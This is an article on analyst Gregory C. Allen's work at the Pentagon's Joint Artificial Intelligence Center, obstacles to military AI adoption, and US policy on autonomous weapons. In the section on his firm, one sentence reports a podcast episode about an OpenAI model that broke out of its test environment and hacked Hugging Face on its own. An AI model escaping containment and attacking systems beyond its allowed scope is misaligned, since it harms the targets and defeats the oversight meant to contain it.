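# Gregory C. Allen on the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Pentagon AI policy and competition with China

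## Gregory Allen's career and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Gregory C. Allen is an American analyst of artificial intelligence, semiconductors and national security. From 2019 to 2022 he worked at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) created in 2018 to speed the adoption of AI across the military. He then spent four years at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and now runs his own research firm. In his public work he has repeatedly argued that the Pentagon's processes hold back military AI more than the technology does, that US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, and that the best way to constrain China is to limit its access to computing power.

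### Before the Pentagon

Allen studied political science at Washington University in St. Louis, then took a joint degree in public policy and business at Harvard. He came to defence policy largely through industry. *Gregory C. Allen*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, lists jobs at the rocket company Blue Origin, Samsung, the robot maker iRobot, the consultancy Avascent and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

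Allen's first widely read work on the subject was *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which he and Taniel Chan wrote at Harvard for IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The Belfer Center published it in July 2017. They argued that future progress in AI could change national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. They also argued that the machine learning of 2017 could already automate much of the labour in analysing satellite images and defending networks.

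Allen and Chan expected the change to come through military, information and economic power. Cheap commercial technology, such as long-range delivery drones, might give weak states and non-state groups a kind of precision strike they had never had. Intelligence agencies would gain more sources for working out the truth, while forged audio and video would make it easier to lie persuasively. A new industrial revolution might also make population size matter less, so a small country with a lead in AI could have unusual influence.

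Allen and Chan drew differing policy lessons from four earlier technologies: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech. In 1899, fear of aerial bombing led to an international treaty against weaponised aircraft, but governments soon abandoned the restraint. Allen and Chan concluded that probably nobody could prevent wider military use of AI, and that governments should aim to manage it safely. The United States, however, gave up developing biological weapons as they became cheaper and simpler to make, because weapons that anyone could afford no longer served its interests. After the Second World War, Britain sold the Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine to the Soviet Union, and Soviet copies powered the MiG-15 fighters that fought in Korea. Allen and Chan used this sale to show that governments must restrict trade in technology as well as promote it.

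All four precedents are technologies that turned out to matter enormously, so Allen and Chan could use them to suggest how governments might behave if AI matters as much, but not to show that it does. For that, they relied on the pace of recent research and most experts' expectation that this pace would continue.

Their 11 recommendations served three goals: keeping the US technological lead, supporting peaceful uses, and managing catastrophic risks. They wanted the Pentagon to run war games on AI and spend heavily on defeating other countries' systems. They wanted the State Department and the National Security Council to study which uses of AI should be restricted by treaty. They also wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up dedicated AI safety organisations. They found that safety had improved in the earlier cases when governments gave a formal body money, talent and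 "the authority and access to win bureaucratic fights."

That month Allen, already a new adjunct fellow at CNAS, discussed the report on a CNAS podcast with the same title, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017). He later became an adjunct senior fellow and wrote or co-wrote seven reports at CNAS, including one on China's AI strategy, according to his biography at Government Executive, a trade publication for federal managers. He also joined five colleagues in a commentary on the Pentagon's first AI strategy, which he would soon have to help carry out.

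### The JAIC from founding to merger

The proposal for a central AI office in the Pentagon predates Allen's report. In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the department's leaders, recommended a well-resourced organisation for applied AI research, according to *JAIC*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the JAIC's creation in a memo of June 27, 2018. He put the chief information officer, Dana Deasy, in charge, according to Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018). The office was to start its first projects within 90 days and take over Project Maven, the Pentagon's pathfinder project for applying AI to data collected by its intelligence aircraft and sensors.

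The JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (no relation to the deputy secretary), also came from Maven. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Shanahan (2019) said the JAIC planned to reuse Maven's data, tools and infrastructure, along with its templates for contracts and testing. He said Pentagon research organisations such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would pursue the next wave of AI, while the JAIC would bring users AI that already worked, much of it commercial.

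The JAIC led "national mission initiatives," which addressed problems that several military services shared. A single service or command led each "component mission initiative," and the JAIC helped with money, tools and advice. The early national initiatives were modest compared with the founders' talk of transforming war. One team tried to predict maintenance problems in H-60 helicopters, because the Army had enough data to train the algorithms and could measure the return. Another adapted Maven's tools for wildfires and hurricanes. Two more dealt with intelligence imagery and with intruders on Pentagon networks. Shanahan wanted "early, demonstrable wins," and he expected each project to produce data and software that later projects could share.

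His testimony also shows how little formal power the office had. The JAIC would coordinate all of the Pentagon's AI projects above $15 million a year, but it would not control their execution or the funding the services gave them. It had to persuade the services to use common tools or stricter tests.

A working prototype also needed an authority to operate (ATO), the security approval required to run software on a Pentagon network. Long-term support usually depends on a program of record, a military acquisition programme with its own budget line and an office responsible for sustaining it. An office that builds a good tool therefore usually needs somebody else's programme to pay for its upkeep.

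Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps became director on October 1, 2020. On November 6, at CSIS's online event *Enabling the 21st Century Operator* (2020), he presented a new direction he called "JAIC 2.0." FedScoop's *'JAIC 2.0' moves away from building products* reported that the center would still make some products but would put most of its effort into helping the rest of the department build and buy AI. The JAIC had developed more than 30 AI products, but Groen told Federal News Network and other reporters at the Pentagon that he made the change because the result was "not transformational enough."

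The new model relied on "flyaway teams," which would visit other offices and help them understand their data and what an AI system would require of it. Groen also counted on the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform on which any unit could work with Pentagon data and write AI software. The department had signed a $106 million contract for it in August. New contract arrangements would make AI easier to buy. The JAIC had always promised shared tools, but Shanahan had treated them as a by-product of early projects, and under Groen they became the main business.

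This version of the JAIC lasted less than two years. In 2022 the Pentagon merged it into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), along with the office of the Chief Data Officer, the data analytics office Advana, and the Defense Digital Service, which fixes internal software and security problems. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence* supported the merger on the grounds that algorithms need data and the Pentagon kept its data in silos. Fifteen departments and organisations within the DoD had funded or worked on AI and related technology in fiscal 2021, often without formal coordination.

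CFR credited the JAIC with putting AI on the Pentagon's agenda, but found that it had too many missions. It arguably focused too little on policy to lead in that area and lacked the technical capacity to lead on algorithms. The case for the merger was a forecast, since the new office had barely begun. It came with a warning that, without a separate organisation to defend AI, future leaders who cared less about it would find it easier to neglect.

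### Allen's part in the JAIC

Allen joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center 15 months after its founding memo. Stevens (2019) announced the appointment for CNAS on September 10, 2019, in *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*. In this first post, Allen advised on the Pentagon's AI strategy, but much of the job was external and covered relations with companies, universities, and Congress, as well as market research and public affairs.

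He later became director of strategy and policy, a post under the JAIC's director. When it hired him, CSIS (2022) said that he had overseen the development and implementation of the DoD's AI strategy, pushed for changes in policy and in how the department recruits and trains people, and worked on rules for AI governance and ethics. It said he had also led frequent talks with governments and militaries in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, including China. The biography in *Gregory C. Allen*, from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, matches this account almost word for word. Both probably draw on a text that Allen or his employer supplied, and they are better evidence of what his job covered than of what he achieved.

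The Pentagon sent its first AI strategy to Congress in 2018 and released an unclassified summary in February 2019, seven months before CNAS announced Allen's move to the JAIC. He was responsible for carrying out that strategy and developing what came next. The JAIC's work on ethics also began before he joined, since Shanahan told the Senate in March 2019 that his staff were helping the Defense Innovation Board with principles for military AI. The 30-odd products were the whole center's work, not Allen's alone, and Groen, as director, announced the turn to JAIC 2.0.

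*Understanding AI Technology* (Allen, 2020), a white paper dated April 24, 2020, explains the basics of AI and machine learning to "non-technical managers, officers, and executives," who approve budgets and decide whether a unit will use a new system. Such training suited the JAIC because it had to work by persuasion, and CFR later counted its introductory "AI 101" effort among the office's successes.

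### CSIS and Decision Tree Research

Allen joined the think tank CSIS on April 14, 2022, as director of its project on AI governance and a senior fellow in its technology programme. On April 3, 2023, CSIS announced the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, with Allen as founding director and a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and CSIS trustee (CSIS, 2023). Allen was to recruit a staff and produce research for officials in the United States and allied countries. At CSIS he wrote the reports on chip export controls that made him prominent outside defence circles, and he testified several times before Congress.

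Allen's role had shrunk by the end of 2025. On November 4, CSIS (2025) named Aalok Mehta, who had worked on AI policy at Google and OpenAI, as the center's director. Allen stayed on as a senior adviser and hosted the center's fortnightly *The AI Policy Podcast*. In the April 16, 2026 episode, CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, he announced that he was leaving and introduced Mehta as the new host.

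Allen is now founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research. *Mr. Gregory Allen*, his speaker biography for the September 2026 chip industry event SEMICON Taiwan, describes the company as an independent research firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies. He writes *Decision Tree*, a newsletter on AI, semiconductors and defence technology, and hosts *The AI Power Podcast*, a weekly programme on AI policy.

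The podcast's subjects in 2026 included Nvidia's whitelist of Asian customers and Chinese chipmaking machines. One episode was about an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own. In 2017, Allen and Chan had warned that AI might automate the skilled labour needed for advanced cyberattacks.

Neither the speaker's biography nor the podcast's description identifies the firm's clients or funders. That information would matter in assessing Allen's current work, because the export controls he writes about determine which chips and machines companies may sell, and to whom.

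## What helped and what held back the Joint AI Center

Allen left the JAIC convinced that the Pentagon could use far more AI than it did, with technology that already existed. In *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, submitted to the Senate's AI Insight Forum on national security in late 2023, he said the barriers had more to do with the department's "policies and processes" than with the state of AI. He asked Congress to provide more money and to remove the barriers that made the money less effective.

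He had set out his evidence that May in CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, a paper based on a private roundtable and dozens of interviews with current and former officials, companies and people from allied countries. It opens with two volunteer engineers in Ukraine who wrote software to find camouflaged targets and got it to soldiers within weeks, whereas Pentagon software routinely takes years. The comparison is good evidence that the technology was ready for at least one useful military task, but weaker evidence about what the Pentagon could do in peacetime, because a country fighting an invasion accepts risks that other governments don't.

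Allen argues that a military AI project needs six things: a problem worth solving, data, access to computers and networks, skilled staff, feedback from users, and a budget that extends beyond development. A project can fail if it lacks any one of them.

Allen was also judging his own former organisation, and his former boss Jack Shanahan commented on drafts of the paper. Applied Intuition, which sells autonomy software to the military, helped pay for it. Blaming rules made elsewhere suits both a former JAIC official and a military supplier, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) put some of the blame on the JAIC itself. Allen's interviews partly reduce the concern about bias, but he does not name many of the people he quotes, so readers cannot check how he chose them.

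### From satellite photographs to a working tool

Allen's running example is a team that wants AI to recognise objects in satellite images. The satellite company Maxar estimates that fully examining one day of its imagery would take 85 years of human labour. Software that picks out the images most likely to matter relieves this bottleneck, and analysts can check its choices. Allen contrasts this with a car factory that is short of engines but triples its production of wheels, and so makes no more cars.

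The JAIC's first obstacle was getting data, such as images, which usually belonged to another office. In CSIS's *The Future of Nvidia’s H200 in China*, a January 2026 podcast episode that also covered the Pentagon's new AI strategy, Allen recalled that JAIC staff had to plead for data. Some offices refused, and others agreed but never delivered it. The JAIC could appeal to the chief information officer, but that official had less power than officials such as the secretary of the Army. One senior executive told Allen that negotiating data rights and sharing agreements took more time than any other part of the job.

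The new strategy, a memo the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, goes furthest on access to data. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth authorised the CDAO, the JAIC's successor, to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify itself within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the dispute or take it to the deputy secretary. Allen thought an office would now need very good reasons to refuse, because it would probably lose the dispute.

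Once it has the images, the team must label them. A classifier needs tens of thousands of labelled images of each kind of object, taken from different angles and in different light. Colin Carroll, a former official whom Allen quotes, said Project Maven employed 400 people to label images and had a budget of $257 million a year. Even so, one of Allen's interviewees said a model trained on Maven's sunny desert scenes performed worse over snow.

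It is harder to blame bureaucracy for this step, because Tesla also needs a large, trained staff to label the pictures its cars learn from. The trouble with snow is a limit of machine learning itself. Allen acknowledges such limits but considers the Pentagon's own obstacles much larger. Hegseth's memo makes data easier to obtain but has no comparable measure for labelling.

The team also needs an authority to operate (ATO) before development starts, because classified images cannot leave government networks. Elsewhere, a developer can download TensorFlow, a free and widely used AI toolkit, and start work at once, but installing it on a Pentagon network may take months. Allen cites a General Services Administration estimate that new software across the government routinely waits 6 to 18 months for an ATO. The estimate is not specific to military AI, where some people think the wait is longer.

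A finished classifier needs permission to run on the network where analysts will use it, and a later update may reopen the whole process. Most Pentagon components have a single official who grants these approvals. One interviewee told Allen that such an official risks more career damage by wrongly approving a system than by wrongly rejecting one.

Hegseth ordered "rapid ATO reciprocity," meaning that one part of the department should accept another's approval instead of repeating the process. He also told the under secretary to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law and escalate other problems. Reciprocity should help most when software moves from one network to another, because somebody still has to grant the first approval.

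Staffing problems and too little contact with users can cause further delays. Allen heard of an AI expert with a doctorate who had to supervise more than 40 people, and of managers who reassigned a developer to oversee contractors because "the government doesn't write code." New staff might wait over a year for a security clearance. Contractors often spoke to users briefly and returned months or years later with a tool that did not suit those users.

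Finally, the team must find money and a long-term owner. Congress divides defence money into categories, known as "colors of money," and spending one category on another's purpose is generally illegal. A research office may build the classifier, a military service may have to buy it, and a combatant command, which runs operations in a region or a field such as cyber, may have to operate it. Each has to plan for its share, often years ahead, and combatant commands generally have no research money.

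Task Force 59, a US Navy unit in the Middle East, found a way around this. Its contractors owned the drones and sensors and ran the AI on commercial computers, and the Navy bought the resulting data. The Navy could pay for the data from its operating budget, and it did not need an ATO because information flowed only one way, onto the military network. The contractors changed their software weekly, and sometimes several times a day during exercises. But the Navy had no program office to buy the systems in large numbers, and the systems could not easily work with military equipment on classified networks.

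JAIC products faced the same gap between a prototype and a permanent owner. Hegseth's answer was seven "pace-setting projects," each with a single leader, a sponsoring organisation and a six-month deadline for a first demonstration by users. But the rules on categories of money are law, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them and the Pentagon still needs Congress to change them.

### Allen's four requests to Congress

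In his Senate statement, Allen called for lasting funds for computing infrastructure that the whole department, or at least a whole service, could share. Each program of record normally builds its own, which leaves operations centres full of one-of-a-kind systems that cannot easily exchange data. His model was Platform One, an Air Force service for building and running software. Teams that use it report that they can issue updates more than ten times a day.

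He also asked for new programs of record for a few important uses of AI, such as the cheap, expendable drones in the Pentagon's Replicator initiative. He wanted Congress to change the requirements process and funding categories so that combatant commands could test systems and supply data. He also wanted career tracks that would let soldiers and civilians earn promotion for technical skill in AI.

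The request for programs of record does not fit easily with the Pentagon's current thinking. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the CDAO's chief, Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee in May that such programs are built for scale but not for speed, and that older ones too often delivered tools that were already obsolete. He presented the pace-setting projects as the remedy. Yet he also said the Pentagon was turning the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command tool that grew out of Project Maven, into a department-wide program of record. The two men seem to differ mainly over timing. Stanley would start with a fast project and find it a permanent home later, while Allen worries about the many projects that never get one.

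### What went right

Allen credits the Pentagon with some progress during the JAIC years, including a 2020 data strategy and a 2021 memo that treated data as a strategic asset, and job codes for AI and data work created in 2022. In February 2022 the Pentagon also issued guidance on the "continuous ATO," which lets a team update its software under agreed tests and does not expire. The first approval probably takes as long as before, but later changes become much faster. The JAIC helped sponsor SUNet, a shared network with this kind of flexible approval. The JAIC's introductory training also helped.

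Three projects that began at the JAIC, Smart Sensor, Maritime Object Detection and Harbinger, were also moving to permanent owners in the military services in 2024. That March, Allen hosted CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), where he questioned two CDAO leaders about getting AI into wider use. The three projects are the best evidence that the JAIC could start something the services wanted to keep. But they were still in transition two years after the JAIC closed, which fits Allen's complaint about the last step.

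### Other explanations

Robert Work, who launched Project Maven as deputy secretary of defense, put more weight on organisation and authority. In 2021 he complained that the Pentagon was not organised to win the AI competition, had no strategy for winning it, and lacked the resources to carry one out. The think tank RAND also concluded that the JAIC had too little authority.

A higher position in the Pentagon hierarchy was evidently not enough to bring rapid progress on AI after 2022. Pentagon leaders wanted an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, and had it report directly to the deputy secretary. Three years later, a paper in a series by Shanahan, published by the think tank SCSP (2025), still described progress on AI and autonomy as steady but "only incremental and linear."

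In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO down a level, under the research and engineering chief. Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent and freed the office to act faster. He was defending his own office's position, but his view is at least consistent with the new powers over data, which are exercised through that chief.

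The JAIC's problems with authority and process are also hard to separate, because it worked under slow rules and had no power to set them aside. In Allen's story about begging for data, the office could not overrule anyone. The remedy he welcomed in 2026 is a quick way to reach somebody who can.

Michael Groen, the JAIC's second director, was more concerned with culture and pace, as his shift to "JAIC 2.0" suggested. Allen's account of the approving official supports part of this view, because an official who will be blamed for a breach but get no credit for a useful tool has good reason to be cautious. A new rule will not change much if officials still have that incentive.

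In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed nine Pentagon strategies and plans related to AI. It found that they did not fully describe the resources, investments and risks involved, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The CDAO later set up a yearly review of its 2023 strategy, which GAO accepted as meeting one of its recommendations. The 2026 memo has a similar gap. Hegseth named several sources of money but gave no budget for the seven projects, and Allen said on the podcast that he was waiting to see how the Pentagon would fund them.

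Some of the trouble may not be specific to the Pentagon. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at CFR, notes that many large organisations, including the Pentagon, have impressive AI pilots that they cannot expand. Officials at the Pentagon and four civilian agencies told GAO that the challenges of buying AI included slow acquisition, data rights, testing and access to experts. That supports Allen's view that process matters, but it weakens his claim that the largest barriers come from the military's unique situation.

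### Money or reform

On the podcast, Allen compared AI projects to flowers at the end of a garden hose. A gardener can get them more water by turning up the tap or straightening a kink in the hose. He thought earlier administrations had overwhelmingly done the first, adding money and staff, and he praised Hegseth for trying to remove the obstacles that kept those resources from reaching projects.

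This is a change of emphasis from 2023, when he told senators that funding had improved but was still only a fraction of the opportunity. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want both and still think that past leaders neglected one. But his description of those leaders is too harsh. The 2021 data memo that Hegseth told the department to enforce and the continuous ATO guidance both date from the Biden administration. Radha Plumb, one of Stanley's predecessors, told Allen in CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* that her office was focusing on shared infrastructure and on ways to buy technology for it. A deadline for refusals and a threat to the budgets of people who don't cooperate are new in 2026. For instance, exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now face a funding review.

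Allen thinks the memo will matter because of these penalties. He recalled meeting a senior leader responsible for AI who did not know that the Pentagon's first AI strategy had a classified annex.

Money and staff remain constraints, and an office with more power to demand data would still need people who can use it. The Pentagon told GAO that it needed more money to fully carry out a recommendation about its AI workforce. DefenseScoop reported that many senior leaders and technical employees had left the CDAO after Trump returned to office, and that its chief technology officer's directorate no longer existed.

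### Speed, security and testing

Critics of the strategy worry that the Pentagon will approve software faster by checking it less. Hegseth gave them reason to worry when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. In a speech that month, which Air University published, he said the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences." A board that exists to remove obstacles may waive useful checks because they are slow.

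Allen accepts that the ATO process addresses a real danger, since bad software could carry Russian or Chinese malware onto a military network. But he thinks the current process probably does more harm than it prevents, and he wants a different one. Some evidence comes from Aaron Weis, then the Navy's chief information officer, who complained that a system with a three-year approval may go without updates for the whole period and become insecure. Continuous approval with automated tests could be faster and safer.

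That reply works better for cybersecurity than for testing whether an AI system does its job, because faster network approval would not catch a system that relies on the wrong cues. Allen left test design out of *Six Questions*, but the paper contains a good argument for designing tests carefully. Researchers at the University of Washington trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and it learned to detect snow in the background instead. Allen warned that a system could score above 99.9 percent in a badly designed test and still fail in use, perhaps disastrously.

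Allen also had reservations about the new strategy. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models on Pentagon networks within 30 days of their public release, but Allen expected the security certification to be very difficult. In January 2026 he also thought AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, were too unreliable for most work involving the use of force.

The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent checks. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees weapons testing cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, though staffing later partly recovered. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February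 2026. GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that the CDAO address the shortage. It also noted that the Pentagon had designed its responsible-AI programme partly to speed adoption, on the theory that soldiers use tools they trust.

### The strategy since January

Stanley told Congress that by May 2026 the CDAO had launched all seven pace-setting projects. GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users, and the department had deployed over 60,000 AI agents through it. The CDAO could also award some flexible contracts in as little as 45 days, down from years. Stanley dated that improvement from July 2025, so the January memo cannot account for all of it.

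Stanley said that in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets, and that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. If he is right, the Pentagon can use AI in war on a large scale. But Maven began in 2017, and Stanley called its tools the result of years of work, so these figures are little evidence of whether a new project now moves faster than one did at the JAIC.

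The user numbers have a similar limitation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the barrier board, said that the Pentagon's AI users had risen from about 80,000 to about 1.5 million within a year, according to ExecutiveGov. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, pointed out that adoption was still below half. Most of these people use models that companies have already trained. They do not have to collect and label military data first, so their experience is weak evidence about the satellite-image team's chances.

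In his written statement, Stanley did not mention the Barrier Removal Board, ATO waiting times or refusals to share data. He also testified two months before the projects' deadline for a first demonstration. The best test of Allen's claim would be figures on how long approvals now take, how many data refusals the under secretary has overturned, and how many prototypes have a permanent owner.

Outsiders may find such figures harder to get. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders but kept its mission and existing programmes, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). After the office's website was redesigned, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the Pentagon to share the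 kind of information the CDAO used to publish.

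## What Pentagon policy says about autonomous weapons

Allen thought some officials were holding back autonomous weapons projects by obeying a rule that does not exist. In his main statement on the subject, the 2022 CSIS essay *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, he argued that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop," meaning a person who takes part in each decision to attack. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive.

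Allen's clearest example was Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, who said in February 2021 that under existing policy "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop." Allen replied that Pelini was "simply wrong."

His other example is weaker. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that for lethal force against a person "you have to have a human in that decision-making process." But Murray presented this as his own limit, which he thought was "well within our current policies," so he may have meant that he was choosing to be stricter than the policy required.

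### Who chooses the target

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Both versions call a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator, even if the operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track and rank them, time its shots and steer itself to the target.

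Neither definition mentions machine learning, so a weapon that runs on simple, decades-old software can be autonomous, while one that uses a lot of modern AI may not be.

An autonomous weapon needs a senior review unless it falls into an exempt category. Under the 2012 version of the policy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition had to certify that the weapon met 11 requirements. The usual rules on law, safety and AI ethics also applied.

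*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) reproduces most of the revised text with notes by Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original. In the 2023 version, senior officials approve a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman, who replaces the chairman as a signatory, sign both times. The research and engineering chief also signs the first approval, and the acquisition chief signs the second.

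The signatories must verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask for more instructions. Its design and planned use must account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and lawyers must review the weapon.

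The 2023 version exempts four categories from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at equipment and not at people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only equipment;
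- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic jamming.

Cyber weapons and mines fall outside the directive altogether.

Allen wrote that no Pentagon organisation had even tried to get a weapon through the senior review, and he took this as perhaps the strongest proof of its rigour, but it isn't very strong evidence. The Congressional Research Service gave a simpler explanation in 2019, that the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. Officers who shared Pelini's belief would not have applied either, because they thought such weapons were already ruled out.

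### Four weapons under the directive

The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, is plainly autonomous. In its autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for radio emissions that match its library of enemy radars, and then dives at the source. Its operator chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. A new American weapon that worked this way would need a senior review because it would attack, not just defend. A second mode with more human control would not exempt it.

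A fire-and-forget missile is usually semi-autonomous, even though nobody controls it after launch. The operator picks the target and launches the missile so that its seeker will probably find only that target when it switches on.

A missile with a smarter seeker is harder to classify. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon, imagined a missile that searches for aircraft with computer vision after launch and that nobody can recall. He argued that such a missile still involves human judgment, since a commander authorises the use of force and an operator decides to launch. But whether it needs a senior review depends on what the operator selected. The revised directive counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a "specific target group," but not every aircraft of a certain model. The missile is therefore semi-autonomous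 if the operator sends it after one formation, but autonomous if the operator sends it to find any bomber of a given type.

The directive does not classify a hypersonic weapon as autonomous if it uses AI only to navigate, however sophisticated the AI is. Allen cited a Pentagon official who wanted autonomy to "optimize flight characteristics" in future hypersonic weapons. Allen worried that foreign governments might misread such remarks, especially about weapons that could carry nuclear warheads.

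A counter-drone gun that picks its own targets is autonomous but usually exempt from senior review. Horowitz compares such systems to the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls the Phalanx but can switch it to automatic when too many missiles or aircraft are coming in for a person to handle. A similar gun that shoots down drones over a base, with an operator able to stop it, would not need a senior review unless it also chose people as targets. So Pelini thought the policy forbade him to do something that, according to Allen, it expressly exempts.

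### Retraining and repeated review

Machine learning creates a problem that the 2012 policy did not address. Developers update a model by retraining it on new data, and they may need to do so quickly when the enemy changes its equipment or the fighting moves to different terrain. Retraining produces new software that may behave differently. Allen warned that if every retraining required another senior review, an already formidable barrier could become insurmountable. Commanders might then have to use an outdated model that makes more mistakes.

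Allen proposed that the senior officials approve the developers' process for updating models instead of each new model. The officials would judge how developers produce new training data and test whether an update is reliable enough to use. They would also specify in advance which new features would trigger another review. Allen compared this to how the car industry handles software updates and safety rules.

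His proposal depends heavily on good tests, because soldiers could use the updated model before any senior official had looked at it.

The Pentagon's answer in 2023 was similar but less specific. A weapon needs another review if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are large enough to take it outside the earlier approval. Routine retraining within those limits therefore probably doesn't require another review, although developers must still test the changes. But developers often retrain a system for a new environment, and a weapon approved only for deserts might need another review if it were retrained for snow. Developers can avoid some repeat reviews by asking for broad approval at the start, but the officials who sign it then have more to check.

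### Allen's requests and the 2023 revision

Allen did not want a broad rewrite. He asked the Pentagon to settle four points, and it did most of what he wanted.

| Allen's request in 2022 | The Pentagon's change in January 2023 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a weapon's "AI-enabled" status affects the requirements | Added testing and ethics requirements for weapons that use AI; using AI does not by itself trigger a senior review | Largely |
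| Explain how the senior review handles retraining | Listed the kinds of change that require another review, but did not create a separate approval for the retraining process | Partly |
| Clarify what makes a weapon autonomous | Kept the core definition and defined "specific target group" | Largely |
| Clarify which weapons need a senior review | Added a flowchart and a working group that advises on individual weapons | Yes |

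Scharre considered the definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the document. Allen had suggested putting a diagram in a separate handbook, and the Pentagon put one in the directive itself. None of this proves that Allen's essay caused the changes, since the Pentagon had already announced the revision when he wrote it and other people knew about the confusion.

Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change," according to the trade publication Breaking Defense, but it did change some rules. The Pentagon added the requirement to keep a weapon within an intended area and the check on risks to anything that is not a target. It also dropped a rule that supervised defensive weapons had to be in the same place as the people they protected, and extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Tests must now provide "sufficient confidence" that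 a weapon works properly, where they previously had to "ensure" it.

The clearer text did not end the confusion. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that people still believed the directive banned autonomous weapons, required a human in the loop and restricted research and prototypes, and that these myths were slowing the military down. He partly blamed the word "loop". A person always authorises the use of force in a military operation but need not approve each shot, and people use "in the loop" for both. A year later, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defence official as saying that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop." The official's department wrote the policy, yet the statement is very close to what Pelini said in 2021.

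### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch agrees with Allen about what the directive allows, and objects to the directive for that reason. In a 2023 critique with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, the group called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control." The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons but require that they stay under such control. The group said more than 70 countries considered a new treaty necessary, urgent and achievable.

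The directive contains no such bans. Officials may approve an autonomous weapon that targets people, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need." Under the 2012 version the senior officials had to request a waiver together, but since 2023 any one of them may request one. Human Rights Watch also pointed out that the policy covers only the Pentagon. It does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in US drone strikes, or the police and border agencies.

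The group also complained that the Pentagon had never explained what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. Outsiders cannot tell how the reviews work in practice. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through a review, an official declined to discuss individual systems.

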